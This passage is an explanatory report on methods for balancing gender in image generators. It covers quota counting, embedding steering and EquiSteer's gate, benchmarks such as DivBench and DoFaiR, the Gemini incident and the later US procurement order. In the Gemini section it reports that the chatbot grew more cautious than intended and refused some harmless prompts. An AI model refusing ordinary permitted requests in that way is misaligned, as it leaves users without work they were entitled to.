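This may have happened with nurses. Sakurai and Sato sorted 210 pictures of nurses from each version into the same combinations of ethnicity and gender that they used for computer programmers. The five most common combinations were all female for the unmodified generator (199 pictures) and the version with DeepSeek-V3 (198). With GPT-4o, three of the top five were male and accounted for 95 pictures. Sakurai and Sato suggest that DeepSeek-V3 overcorrected in favour of women. A simpler explanation would be that the list contained only "female".

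Their occupational tests used neutral prompts, so they don't measure how often the language model fails to drop gender from the list when the prompt is "a male doctor". A failure could produce a prompt such as "a photo of a male doctor, gender: female". Kim and colleagues similarly tried adding a gender to the end of prompts, which steered neutral prompts well but interfered with prompts that already stated the other gender.

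### Counting towards a quota

*DebiasPI* (Bonna, Huang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the random choice with a running count. It is designed for someone like a newspaper editor who needs a varied set of pictures from a commercial generator and can't retrain it. The editor sets a quota, such as 25 women and 25 men. For each picture, the program sends DALL·E 3 a headline and the number of women and men still needed, and tells it to pick a gender and draw the person. The program then uses either DALL·E 3's own report or a separate classifier to determine which gender was drawn, and subtracts one from the number still needed. Once a gender's quota is filled, the program tells DALL·E 3 to stop drawing that gender.

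The method was tested on 200 invented headlines about career success, such as "From School Janitor to Esteemed School Superintendent". The table compares the full method with weaker instructions.

| Instructions to DALL·E 3 | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of gender | 98.5% | 1.5% |
| A list of two genders to choose from | 71% | 29% |
| The list and a request for 50% of each | 56% | 44% |
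| The same request, with a running count | 50% | 50% |

Asking for equal numbers removes most of the gender imbalance, and the count removes the rest. The method also works for other targets. When the researchers asked for 90% women in a set of 50, they got 45 women and 5 men.

The 98.5% figure is surprising because the generator's maker had announced a policy of varying the people in its images when the prompt doesn't specify them. Whatever the reason, the policy had little effect on gender for these headlines, so researchers have to count the pictures rather than rely on a company's description of its rule.

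A quota can conflict with prompts that specify gender. If the places for men are full and the next headline is about a male nurse, the program must either override the headline or break the quota. Bonna and colleagues avoided this by having ChatGPT write headlines without names, gender or race. A version for general use could exempt prompts that specify gender from both the instruction and the count, as Cheng and colleagues' program does.

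### A push too weak to override the prompt

Kim and colleagues' own method, weak guidance, works on the text embedding and doesn't check the prompt at all. It relies on a quirk of the text encoder, which always produces the same number of positions, however short the prompt is. The words fill the first few positions, a marker shows where the text ends, and padding fills the rest. The method has four steps:

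1. Subtract the embedding of an empty text from the embedding of "female" to get a direction for women, and do the same with "male" for men.
2. Pick one of the two directions at random for each picture.
3. Add it to the prompt's embedding, but only from the end-of-text marker onward.
4. Use the altered embedding for the early denoising steps, then alternate between the altered and the original one.

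In symbols, where c is the prompt's embedding and a is the chosen direction:

new embedding = c + m × a

The mask m is 0 at the positions of the prompt's words and 1 from the marker onward. In "a photo of a male doctor", the position for "male" keeps its original values, which work against a push towards women. Kim and colleagues found that the positions after the words carry enough information to set the gender when the prompt is neutral, but usually not enough to override a stated one. Adding the direction at every position overrode most requests for men.

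The table compares weak guidance with Fair Diffusion and EquiSteer on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using the eight occupations from the test of overrides.

| Method | Average parity gap, neutral | Correct when asked for a woman | Correct when asked for a man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair Diffusion | 0.167 | 91% | 47% |
| Weak guidance | 0.167 | 99% | 97% |
| EquiSteer | 0.051 | 99% | 99% |

Weak guidance balances neutral prompts exactly as well as Fair Diffusion on average, and it follows about twice as many requests for images of men. That degree of balance is therefore possible without overriding as many requests as Fair Diffusion did.

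Weak guidance has little effect on the strongest stereotypes. It raised the share of men among nurses only from 0.7% to 3.9%, and the share of women among technicians only from 0.7% to 16.4%. For nurses it may do more harm than good, because it added about three men per hundred pictures when the prompt left gender open, but reduced how often "a male nurse" produced a man from 100% to 90%.

Most of the skew also remained in newer models. The average gap fell from 0.363 to 0.242 on Stable Diffusion XL and from 0.481 to 0.349 on Stable Diffusion 3. A stronger correction would presumably reduce the skew further on neutral prompts, but it would also override the requested gender in more of the prompts that specify one, because a single setting controls both kinds of prompt.

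### A gate inside the image generator

EquiSteer uses a gate to decide whether the prompt states a gender, and it steers the gender in the image only if the prompt doesn't. The steering can be strong because it isn't meant to act on prompts that state a gender. The gate and the steering both work on the output of the cross-attention layers, where the prompt's words affect the regions of the picture.

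Gaintseva and colleagues first combined nine pairs of phrases, such as "a man" and "a woman", with 14 contexts, such as "on a beach" and "playing guitar". From the resulting 126 pairs of prompts, they computed separate steering vectors for each cross-attention layer at each denoising step. These vectors are lists of numbers that represent a direction towards "male" or "female" inside the network.

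The gate measures how strongly the picture already points in one of those directions. At the first denoising step, in one chosen layer, the program takes the output at each position in the image and calculates its dot product with the steering vector. (It multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, which gives a large total when the lists point the same way.) The signal is the largest of these totals:

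signal = maximum over image positions k of (output at k · steering vector)

The maximum is more useful than the average here, because the evidence of gender may sit in one small part of the picture.

The program then needs a threshold. Gaintseva and colleagues set it using two occupations that don't appear in their tests, cleaner and counselor. They generated ten pictures for each prompt, with a stated gender and without one, and took the midpoint between the two average signals:

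threshold = (average signal with a stated gender + average signal without one) ÷ 2

If the averages were 10 and 4, the threshold would be 7. "Male" and "female" each have their own threshold. When the signal exceeds either one, the program treats the prompt as explicit about gender and lets the generator draw the picture normally.

Otherwise it picks a gender with equal probability and changes the cross-attention output in three steps, which it repeats at every layer and every denoising step:

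1. Remove any part of the output that lies along the two gender directions.
2. Add the steering vector for the chosen gender, at the average strength that prompts stating that gender produce.
3. Rescale the result to its original length.

Suppose the output has only two numbers, (3, 5). The first represents gender, with positive values for men, and the second represents everything else. Removing the gender value gives (0, 5). If the program has picked a woman and the usual strength is 4, the second step gives (−4, 5). Without removal, the result would be (−1, 5), a much weaker signal for a woman, and the picture might mix features of both genders.

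### What the gate adds

Gaintseva and colleagues tested the parts of EquiSteer separately on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They report every result as a distance from one half, even for prompts that specify a gender. The ideal distance is 0 for a neutral prompt, which should produce an even split, and 0.5 for "a male doctor", which should produce only men. When the prompt specifies a gender, a distance of 0.379 therefore means that about 88% of the pictures showed that gender (0.5 + 0.379 = 0.879).

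| Version | Neutral prompts (ideal 0) | Prompts for a woman (ideal 0.5) | Prompts for a man (ideal 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the chosen gender | 0.165 | 0.481 | 0.379 |
| Adding, after removing existing gender | 0.095 | 0.394 | 0.230 |
| Adding and removing, with the gate | 0.051 | 0.492 | 0.495 |

The gate applies removal only when the prompt leaves gender open. When the prompt asks for a man, removal without the gate produces men in 73% of images, and adding the gate brings the share back to more than 99%. For "a male teacher", removal without the gate gave a distance of 0.100 from an even split, which could mean either 60% or 40% men.

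With the gate, the parity gap on neutral prompts also appears to shrink, from 0.095 to 0.051. This is odd, because a gate can only exempt a neutral prompt from balancing, which should leave the gap unchanged or widen it unless the balancing had overshot. Sample size may explain part of the difference, since smaller samples inflate the parity gap. Every result for a single occupation in the versions without a gate is a whole percentage, consistent with 100 pictures each, whereas the main test of the full method used 1,000.

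The 0.051 gap is in doubt. The same method had a gap of 0.253 in a separate test of the threshold, using the same model and the normal threshold setting. With that gap, the method would be worse than weak guidance on neutral prompts.

### Moving the threshold

The separate test multiplied the threshold by different amounts. At a multiplier of 0, the gate exempts every prompt, so the generator behaves as if unmodified. At higher multipliers, the gate exempts fewer prompts and EquiSteer changes more pictures. The second figure in each cell is the share of correct pictures when the prompt asked for a woman, and the third is the share when it asked for a man.

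| Threshold multiplied by | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion XL | SANA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.430; 99%; 99% | 0.375; 100%; 99% | 0.463; 100%; 100% |
| 1 (normal) | 0.253; 99%; 99% | 0.120; 100%; 99% | 0.153; 100%; 100% |
| 1.5 | 0.128; 93%; 99% | 0.105; 100%; 99% | 0.070; 90%; 100% |
| 2 | 0.113; 88%; 96% | 0.060; 100%; 98% | 0.065; 59%; 56% |

At the normal setting, the gate protects explicit prompts almost perfectly on all three models, but it seems to exempt many neutral ones too. If the gap at the highest setting is what EquiSteer achieves when it acts on every neutral prompt, a rough estimate of the share that the gate wrongly exempts is:

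exempted share = (gap at 1 − gap at 2) ÷ (gap at 0 − gap at 2)

This gives about 44% for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 19% for Stable Diffusion XL and 22% for SANA.

Those estimates are much higher than the paper's direct measurements. For the less reliable of the two gender directions on Stable Diffusion 1.5, Gaintseva and colleagues report that the gate wrongly exempts 5% of neutral prompts and misses 3% of explicit ones. They also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen explicit prompt gives a stronger signal than a randomly chosen neutral one, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than chance. The same direction scored 0.899, although the paper's text gives 0.988 as the minimum for any model and attribute.

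The direct measurements are also inconsistent with each other. A gate with error rates of 5% and 3% must have an AUROC of at least 0.95 × 0.97, or about 0.92, so the reported AUROC of 0.899 and the error rates can't describe the same set of pictures. Gaintseva and colleagues also say they measured the separation with the calibration prompts, such as "a photo of a male cleaner", which is an easy test for a gate whose threshold comes from prompts about cleaners. A word such as "nurse" may produce a strong female signal on its own, and the gate would then misclassify the stereotype as a request. This would explain the high estimates from the threshold test, though nobody has checked it for each occupation.

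Long prompts make wrong exemptions more likely, because the signal tends to grow with prompt length. For prompts that also described a setting or an activity, the gap at the normal threshold was 0.160 on Stable Diffusion XL and 0.156 on SANA. Gaintseva and colleagues recommend doubling the threshold for such prompts on Stable Diffusion XL, which cut the gap to 0.078, and multiplying it by 1.5 on SANA, which cut the gap to 0.074. But they checked the effect on explicit requests only with short prompts, and in that check the recommended setting on SANA already got one in ten requests for a woman wrong.

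The gate could use a language model instead of the image generator's internal signals to judge whether the prompt specifies a gender, and leave the removal and injection to EquiSteer. This would avoid relying on signals in which stereotypes can look like requests, but the language model would make its own mistakes, as DeepSeek-V3's one-gender lists show.

### What gate errors cost

Even a small error rate affects many images on a popular service. If a gate misses 2% of explicit prompts and the balancing method redraws those pictures with an even chance of each gender, 1% of explicit requests will produce an image of the wrong gender. That is 10,000 wrong images for every million explicit requests.

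This assumes that the balancing completely overrides the prompt. Without its gate, EquiSteer got about 19% of explicit prompts wrong on Stable Diffusion 1.5, averaged over requests for women and men. At that rate, the 20,000 missed prompts would produce about 3,800 wrong pictures. On SANA with the loosest threshold, about 43% were wrong, which would mean about 8,600 wrong pictures. Stronger balancing makes each missed prompt more likely to produce a wrong picture, so a method that controls gender very well on neutral prompts needs a more accurate gate than a weaker method does.

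Tests of a few hundred pictures can't detect such low error rates. If 300 pictures of "a male nurse" all show men, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 pictures without an error.

The opposite error is to exempt neutral prompts from the rule, which leaves them at the generator's default. Suppose that default is 99% women for nurses and the method is otherwise perfect. Exempting 5% of a million neutral requests would then produce about 524,500 women, compared with 500,000 under an even split. If the gate exempts 44%, as the threshold test suggests for Stable Diffusion 1.5, the total rises to about 716,000.

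Users notice overrides more easily than a remaining skew, and a midpoint threshold doesn't account for this. A developer could instead decide how many overrides are acceptable, find the highest threshold that stays within that limit on a large and varied set of explicit prompts, and report the parity gap that remains. The threshold test shows why each model needs its own setting. When the threshold is doubled on Stable Diffusion XL, the gap halves and the share of requests for men that the model follows drops by about one percentage point. On SANA, doubling it gives results close to those from ignoring the user's request.

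### Several people in one picture

The prompt "A male doctor and a nurse" specifies the doctor's gender but not the nurse's. A correct system would always draw the doctor as a man and draw the nurse as a woman about half the time. EquiSteer can't do this because it makes one decision for the whole picture.

| What the program does | Doctor | Nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Treats the prompt as explicit | Man, as requested | Default, nearly always a woman |
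| Treats it as neutral and picks "female" | Pushed towards a woman | Pushed towards a woman |
| Treats it as neutral and picks "male" | Man, as requested | Pushed towards a man |

If the gate works as intended, the word "male" keeps the doctor male but also turns off balancing for the nurse, so the picture shows the most stereotyped pair, a male doctor and a female nurse. If the gate misses the word, the nurse is equally likely to be a man or a woman, but balancing pushes the doctor toward being female in half of the pictures, even though the user asked for a man.

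The program has a subtler problem when the prompt leaves both people's gender open, as in "a CEO and a nurse in a meeting". It makes one random choice and adds the same steering vector everywhere in the picture. If this worked perfectly, every picture would show two women or two men. Half of the CEOs and half of the nurses would be women overall, but no picture would show a woman and a man together. Separate choices for each person would give a mixed pair half the time. Weak guidance also picks one direction per picture, so it should have the same limitation.

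Gaintseva and colleagues propose a gate for each person as future work. A program could use cross-attention to find the region for "nurse", check the signal there, and steer only that region. This would depend on the regions being distinct at the first denoising step, when the image is still almost pure noise.

Rewriting handles such prompts more naturally, because a language model can change one phrase and leave the other alone. Half of the time it would write "a male doctor and a female nurse", and otherwise "a male doctor and a male nurse". However, the image generator doesn't always attach each word to the right person. In OpenAI's example of a woman playing the violin beside a man playing the guitar, describing the guitarist as Asian tended to make the violinist look Asian too, but describing him as African did not. The safest rewrite therefore describes everyone in the picture, which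 may be why the instruction quoted on the forum is to specify each person's gender.

Even a prompt about one person can produce two figures. When Bonna and colleagues gave DALL·E 3 a list of races, or of races and genders, to choose from, 93 of 200 pictures had two panels, showing the person before and after success. Some showed a woman before and a man after, as if they were the same person. To avoid this, the researchers asked for a single person facing forward. If a service can't restrict its users' pictures like that, a program would have to give both figures the same gender.

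## Prompts that imply a gender without stating it

"A portrait of a pope" contains no gender word, so a gate that looks only for words such as "male" and "female" treats it as a neutral prompt. A balance rule that works perfectly then makes half of the popes women. A gate could instead read signals inside the image generator, but these may look alike for "a pope" and "a CEO" if the generator nearly always draws a man for both. Telling the two prompts apart requires knowing that a Church rule explains the male popes and a stereotype explains the male CEOs.

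### Facts, conventions and stereotypes

A prompt can settle a person's gender without a word like "male" in at least six ways.

| What settles the gender | Example | Kind of claim | When the other gender would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gendered noun | "an actress" | Convention of language | If usage changes |
| An institution's rule | "a pope" | Fact about the institution | In fiction, or if the rule changes |
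| The historical record | "US presidents to date" | Fact with a date | In fiction, or after a woman takes office |
| A named person | "Marie Curie at work" | Fact about one person | In fiction |
| A pronoun | "a doctor checking her notes" | Convention of grammar | If the pronoun refers to someone else |
| The situation | "a patient giving birth" | Fact with rare exceptions | If the patient is a transgender man |

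Popes and US presidents have all been men, but a prompt set in the future doesn't always imply a man. "A US president in 2060" leaves the gender open because no law stops a woman from becoming president, while "a pope in 2060" still suggests a man, unless the Church changes its rule that only men can be pope. Any list of facts about office holders also needs updating, because a language model trained before the first woman becomes president would continue to treat "the US president" as male.

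A pronoun is reliable evidence of a person's gender only if the program works out whom it refers to. In "a doctor checking her blood pressure", "her" could mean the doctor or a patient. A program that always attached the pronoun to the nearest occupation would exempt some neutral prompts by mistake.

A useful test is whether a picture of the other gender would contradict the prompt or only surprise the viewer. A male nurse surprises some people but doesn't contradict "a photo of a nurse", so that prompt is neutral even where most nurses are women. Prompts with details that only hint at a gender are neutral too. In their search for prompts with hidden skews, Plitsis and colleagues found that "pink", "child" and the activity of reading all pushed the generator towards women. A picture of a man reading to a child in a pink room would still fit a prompt with those details, so the balance rule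 should apply.

Users sometimes want to change an implied gender on purpose. Someone illustrating an alternate history might ask for "a female pope" or "a woman as the first US president". People rarely do this with gendered nouns, since anyone who wants a man can write "actor" instead of "actress". These requests are explicit prompts, and a system can handle them by checking in this order:

1. If the prompt states a gender, draw that gender, even if it contradicts a rule or the historical record.
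2. If the prompt implies a gender, draw the implied one.
3. If it does neither, apply the target share.

A system that put historical facts ahead of stated genders would turn the female pope back into a man, which is also an override.

### What Gemini drew in February 2024

The best-known failure with implied attributes came from Google's chatbot Gemini, which gained an image feature in early February 2024. A popular account on X posted Gemini's pictures for "America's Founding Fathers", "Vikings" and "the Pope". The magazine Reason reports that none of the people in them were white and at least one of the popes was a woman. Most of the anger at the pictures was about race, so the female pope is the clearest gender case.

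Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people and, on 23 February, published an explanation titled *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). It described two failures. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Gemini had also become far more cautious over time than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts.

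Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, made nearly the same distinction between neutral prompts and others. He wrote that users who ask for football players or someone walking a dog may want a range of people, while those who ask for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical context, should get what they asked for. His examples concern ethnicity, but he extended the point about range to "any other characteristic".

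He did not explain whether the tuning rewrote prompts or changed the image model, Imagen 2. That model drew mostly men in Google's later tests and would be unlikely to draw a female pope unless asked to, which suggests that Google added something for Gemini.

Raghavan promised extensive testing before the feature returned. The Associated Press, in *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* (2025), carried by MarketBeat, reports that Google fixed the product after taking it down. In a test designed partly in response to the incident, Google's next image model, Imagen 3, rarely drew people whom the prompt ruled out, but it had the opposite fault of showing too little variety when the prompt left the choice open.

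### DivBench

That test is DivBench, which *Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025) introduced to measure both missing and unwanted diversity. The paper attributes the Gemini pictures to Imagen 3, but Google says the model was Imagen 2. Felix Friedrich also led the work on Fair Diffusion.

DivBench has 60 entries, each a short description of a person:

- 20 have no assigned attribute, such as "farmer", "CEO" and "housekeeper", and should produce a full range of people.
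- 20 have an assigned gender, such as "actress", "pope" and "president of the United States".
- 20 have an assigned race, such as "Maasai person" and "samurai".

The researchers checked the assignments against Wikipedia and Wikidata, a public database of facts. For example, a query for "King of France" returns every king on record with his gender, and all are men. They then generated 100 images per entry with each of nine generators. The vision-language model LLaVA labelled each person as female or male and as African, East Asian, Indian or Western.

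Two measures borrowed from information retrieval turn the labels into scores:

- Precision = correct labels ÷ labels that appear in the images
- Recall = correct labels ÷ labels that should appear

Low precision is a sign of unwanted diversity, and low recall is a sign of missing diversity. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). For gender alone, two typical failures work out like this:

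| Entry | Labels that should appear | Labels that appear | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pope | Man | Man, woman | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| CEO | Man, woman | Man | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

F1 therefore treats an unwanted female pope and a missing female CEO as equally bad.

Nearly all the generators had high precision, so they rarely contradicted an assigned attribute. Their recall varied widely, and Stable Diffusion, FLUX, Imagen and DALL·E all omitted many people they should have shown. Adobe Firefly had the highest recall and the best F1, although it contradicted assigned attributes more often than the others. DALL·E came second on F1, mainly because of its precision. The published scores combine gender and race, so Firefly's errors could be mostly about race.

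Read literally, the formulas depend on whether a label appears, not how often. Recall therefore has the same weakness as the share of single-gender prompts, so a set of images showing 99 male CEOs and one woman would get perfect recall on gender. The literal reading also makes precision sensitive to labelling mistakes. If LLaVA mistook 1% of male popes for women, 63% of sets of 100 images would contain at least one such mistake, which would halve the set's precision on gender. The high precision of most generators suggests that such mistakes were rare or that the researchers ignored stray labels.

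### Letting a language model decide

Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues also tried three ways of adding diversity to Stable Diffusion 3.5. The simplest, a version of Fair Diffusion that chose gender and race at random, added variety but lowered precision.

For the other two, a language model called Llama 3 first decided which attributes were open. It completed a sentence of this form several times for each entry, and the researchers took the majority answer:

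"The face of a {example} is that of a [gender] person from [race] descent."

One version of the method then used the answers to decide which adjustments Fair Diffusion should apply, and the other wrote the chosen attributes into the prompt. Both had higher precision and recall than the random version. Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues found that rewriting the prompt did best on every measure, and that it also outperformed Firefly.

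Rewriting the prompt with a language model may have an advantage here because it states the implied gender. The image generators did better with terms such as "firewoman", which contain the gender, than with "pope", where they had to rely on learned associations. If the language model changes "pope" to "a male pope", the generator no longer has to rely on an association between popes and men.

Majority voting reduces random errors but can make stereotyped ones more frequent. If a language model completed the sentence for "nurse" with only "female" 70% of the time, the majority of five votes would be wrong 84% of the time. DivBench's 20 open entries include housekeeper and flight attendant, which test for this a little, but 20 is a small sample of the neutral prompts people write.

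### Labels that people could dispute

Each of the 20 entries with an assigned gender is worth five percentage points of an average over that group, so a few doubtful labels matter. Several are doubtful:

- "Witch" has an assigned gender, but five of the nineteen people hanged for witchcraft at Salem were men.
- "Geisha" does too, although the first geisha were men.
- "Emperor" is on the same list, but Wu Zetian ruled China under that title in the seventh and eighth centuries.
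- "Maid" has an assigned gender while "housekeeper" has none, so two names for similar work carry opposite expectations.

"Sumo wrestler" poses the reverse problem because DivBench lists it among the open entries, but professional sumo, like the papacy, admits only men. Women do compete in amateur sumo, but a generator that drew only men would lose recall for following the professional rule.

Some entries also imply more than one attribute. "Maharani", "sheikha" and "suffragette" are in the group with an assigned race, but each also implies a woman. The paper defines groups by single attributes and notes that other categorisations would be equally valid. If the scoring treated gender as open for these entries, it would reward a generator for drawing men.

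The Wikidata check works well for offices with a complete list of holders, but less well for broader groups. *Synthetic History* (2025), a study of how generators depict the past, concludes that no reliable factual baseline was available for its wide range of periods and activities, so it uses a language model's estimates, which it describes as a coarse approximation. Such estimates can reveal an extreme skew, but they can't justify treating a single figure of an unexpected gender as an error.

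Fu and colleagues mixed the two kinds of prompt when they tested FairImagen on "the Pope", "the King of France" and "a middle ages blacksmith". A method that changes the prompt added women to these images, while FairImagen kept the expected gender. Keeping the pope and the king male is a success, because rules kept women out of both positions. A female medieval blacksmith would only be unusual, so counting one as an error repeats the mistake of treating "CEO" as male. The comparison in EquiSteer suggested that FairImagen changes little, which may be part of the reason it kept the popes male.

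*VMDT* (2025) extends the idea to video models. Its tests include a check for "overkill fairness", meaning that a model gives up factual or historical accuracy in pursuit of fairness.

### The cost in historical accuracy

DivBench tests image models on single figures. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests them on groups in real historical events, where the correct image may show only men, only women or both. Its benchmark, DoFaiR, has 756 entries, 156 of them about gender. Each of these lists an event, a group that took part, the most common gender in that group and all the genders present.

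GPT-4o proposed the events and groups. A program then searched Wikipedia for evidence, which GPT-4o used to label each entry. Two volunteers checked 30 of the gender entries. They judged that the list of genders present was correct every time and that the most common gender was correct in 88% of cases.

The researchers asked DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 for pictures of each group, with and without an added diversity instruction. One such instruction was to draw the group as if people of any gender could belong to it. A face classifier recorded which genders appeared. The table gives DALL·E 3's gender results for that instruction. The middle column is the share of genders that the picture correctly included or left out. The last column is the number of pictures with an extra gender minus the number with a missing one, converted from the paper's diversity score.

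| Added to the prompt | Genders correctly shown or left out | Net pictures with an extra gender, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.4% | 10 |
| Diversity instruction | 69.7% | 42 |
| The same, plus "think step by step" | 71.8% | 45 |
| The same, plus facts a language model recalls | 78.1% | 21 |
| The same, plus facts from Wikipedia | 79.3% | 2 |

The instruction mostly added a second gender without changing which gender was in the majority. DALL·E 3 showed the correct majority in 82.8% of cases without the instruction and 81.3% with it. Stable Diffusion's accuracy fell slightly, from 71.8% to 70.7%.

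Asking a language model to reason step by step didn't help. Even when the model worked out that only men had taken part, it could still plan to change that, because it was still instructed to add diversity. Supplying the historical facts did help, and with facts from Wikipedia the pictures were slightly more accurate than without the diversity instruction. However, this comparison favours the Wikipedia version, because it finds its facts with the same search procedure that produced the benchmark's answers.

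The near-zero figure in the last row also understates the errors. About a fifth of the genders were still wrong, so the program must have added a gender to some pictures and dropped one from nearly as many others.

Wan and colleagues report a 181.66% increase in divergence from the true level of diversity. This is the average of four percentage increases for DALL·E 3, two for race and two for gender. The race increases are 50% and 63%, while the gender increases are about 305% and 309% because the starting value was small. One of the gender rows is identical to a row for Stable Diffusion, to two decimal places, and is probably a copying error. Without it, the average would be about 139%. The table above doesn't use that row.

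### The US executive order

The Gemini pictures were later used as an argument in American policy. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order on which language models federal agencies may buy. Its opening section describes a model that "changed the race or sex of historical figures", including the Pope, and attributes this to training that put diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) ahead of accuracy. The order also counts "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" as DEI, and that phrase is broad enough to cover a rule that balances the numbers of men and women in pictures of doctors.

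Agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer truthfully when prompted for factual information or analysis, and must prioritize historical accuracy. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user prompts for them or can readily see them. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke these terms and failed to fix the problem, the vendor pays for removing the model.

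These requirements are narrower than the opening section. The order defines a language model as one that produces natural-language responses, which excludes a stand-alone image generator, even though the main example is about images. "A photo of a doctor" is arguably not a request for factual information. A user who asks for a female pope has prompted for one, and a developer could argue that a published balance rule is readily accessible to users. It is also unclear whether showing equal numbers of male and female doctors counts as an ideological judgement.

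The White House budget office issued its guidance on 11 December 2025. In it, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies to request at least four things from vendors of language models:

- a policy on acceptable use
- a summary document about the model, the system or its data
- resources that help people use the product properly
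- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles

Agencies can ask for more, including the vendor's own bias tests and the standing instructions a model receives before the user's prompt, which might contain a chatbot's balance rule. For image generators, Vought asks agencies to draw on the guidance "where practicable" when deciding what documentation to require. The memo lapses after two years unless the budget office extends it.

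Its effect on contracts has varied between agencies. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, adopted a contract clause that took effect on 19 October 2026. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the final version mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on ideological judgements, after companies objected. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately, though the government may still test for bias and unsolicited ideological content. The Pentagon, by contrast, described compliance with the White House directives as mandatory in a memo of 20 October and supplied template contract language, according to Harper (2026) in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*.

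### What supporters and critics answer

Supporters present the order as a standard of accuracy. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reports that David Sacks, the White House adviser who helped design the order, told reporters that models should not sacrifice truthfulness to ideological bias. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, told the Associated Press that the order "doesn't even prohibit an ideological agenda" and mainly requires disclosure. The order's text largely supports Chilson's reading.

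The investor Marc Andreessen, a Trump adviser, called Gemini's pictures "100% intentional". Raghavan acknowledged on Google's behalf that the company deliberately tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but he and Andreessen disagree about whether Google also meant the tuning to change historical figures. The published evidence doesn't show that it did, and a rule that doesn't check for implied gender would produce a female pope whether or not its designers intended one.

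Some critics agree that the pictures were a failure but reject the order as a remedy. An essay in Tech Policy Press treats the pictures as a design error that testing and retraining can fix. Gizmodo objects that the order omits biases in the other direction, such as the stereotypes that image generators reinforce. This complaint about its examples is fair, because audits have found far more cases of image generators leaving out female scientists than anyone has found of them showing popes as women.

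Others worry about government pressure. A Brookings commentary called the policy "coerced ideological compliance". Ryan Hauser of the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, told the Associated Press that ideological neutrality in AI models is "just unworkable" and that companies will change their speech to suit whoever is in power. A company that feared losing contracts might stop balancing gender in its images altogether, which would prevent images of female popes but would also mean that CEOs are still shown as men.

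Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, supports the aim of unbiased systems but argues that the guidance lets vendors assess themselves and is lenient on existing contracts. She also objects that complaints about a model's output go to the vendor. The guidance partly addresses this by requiring agencies to set up their own reporting process as well, but it doesn't require an independent test. A vendor could therefore satisfy the documentation rules without anyone outside the company counting how often its generator shows the wrong gender for prompts such as "a pope" or "a male nurse".
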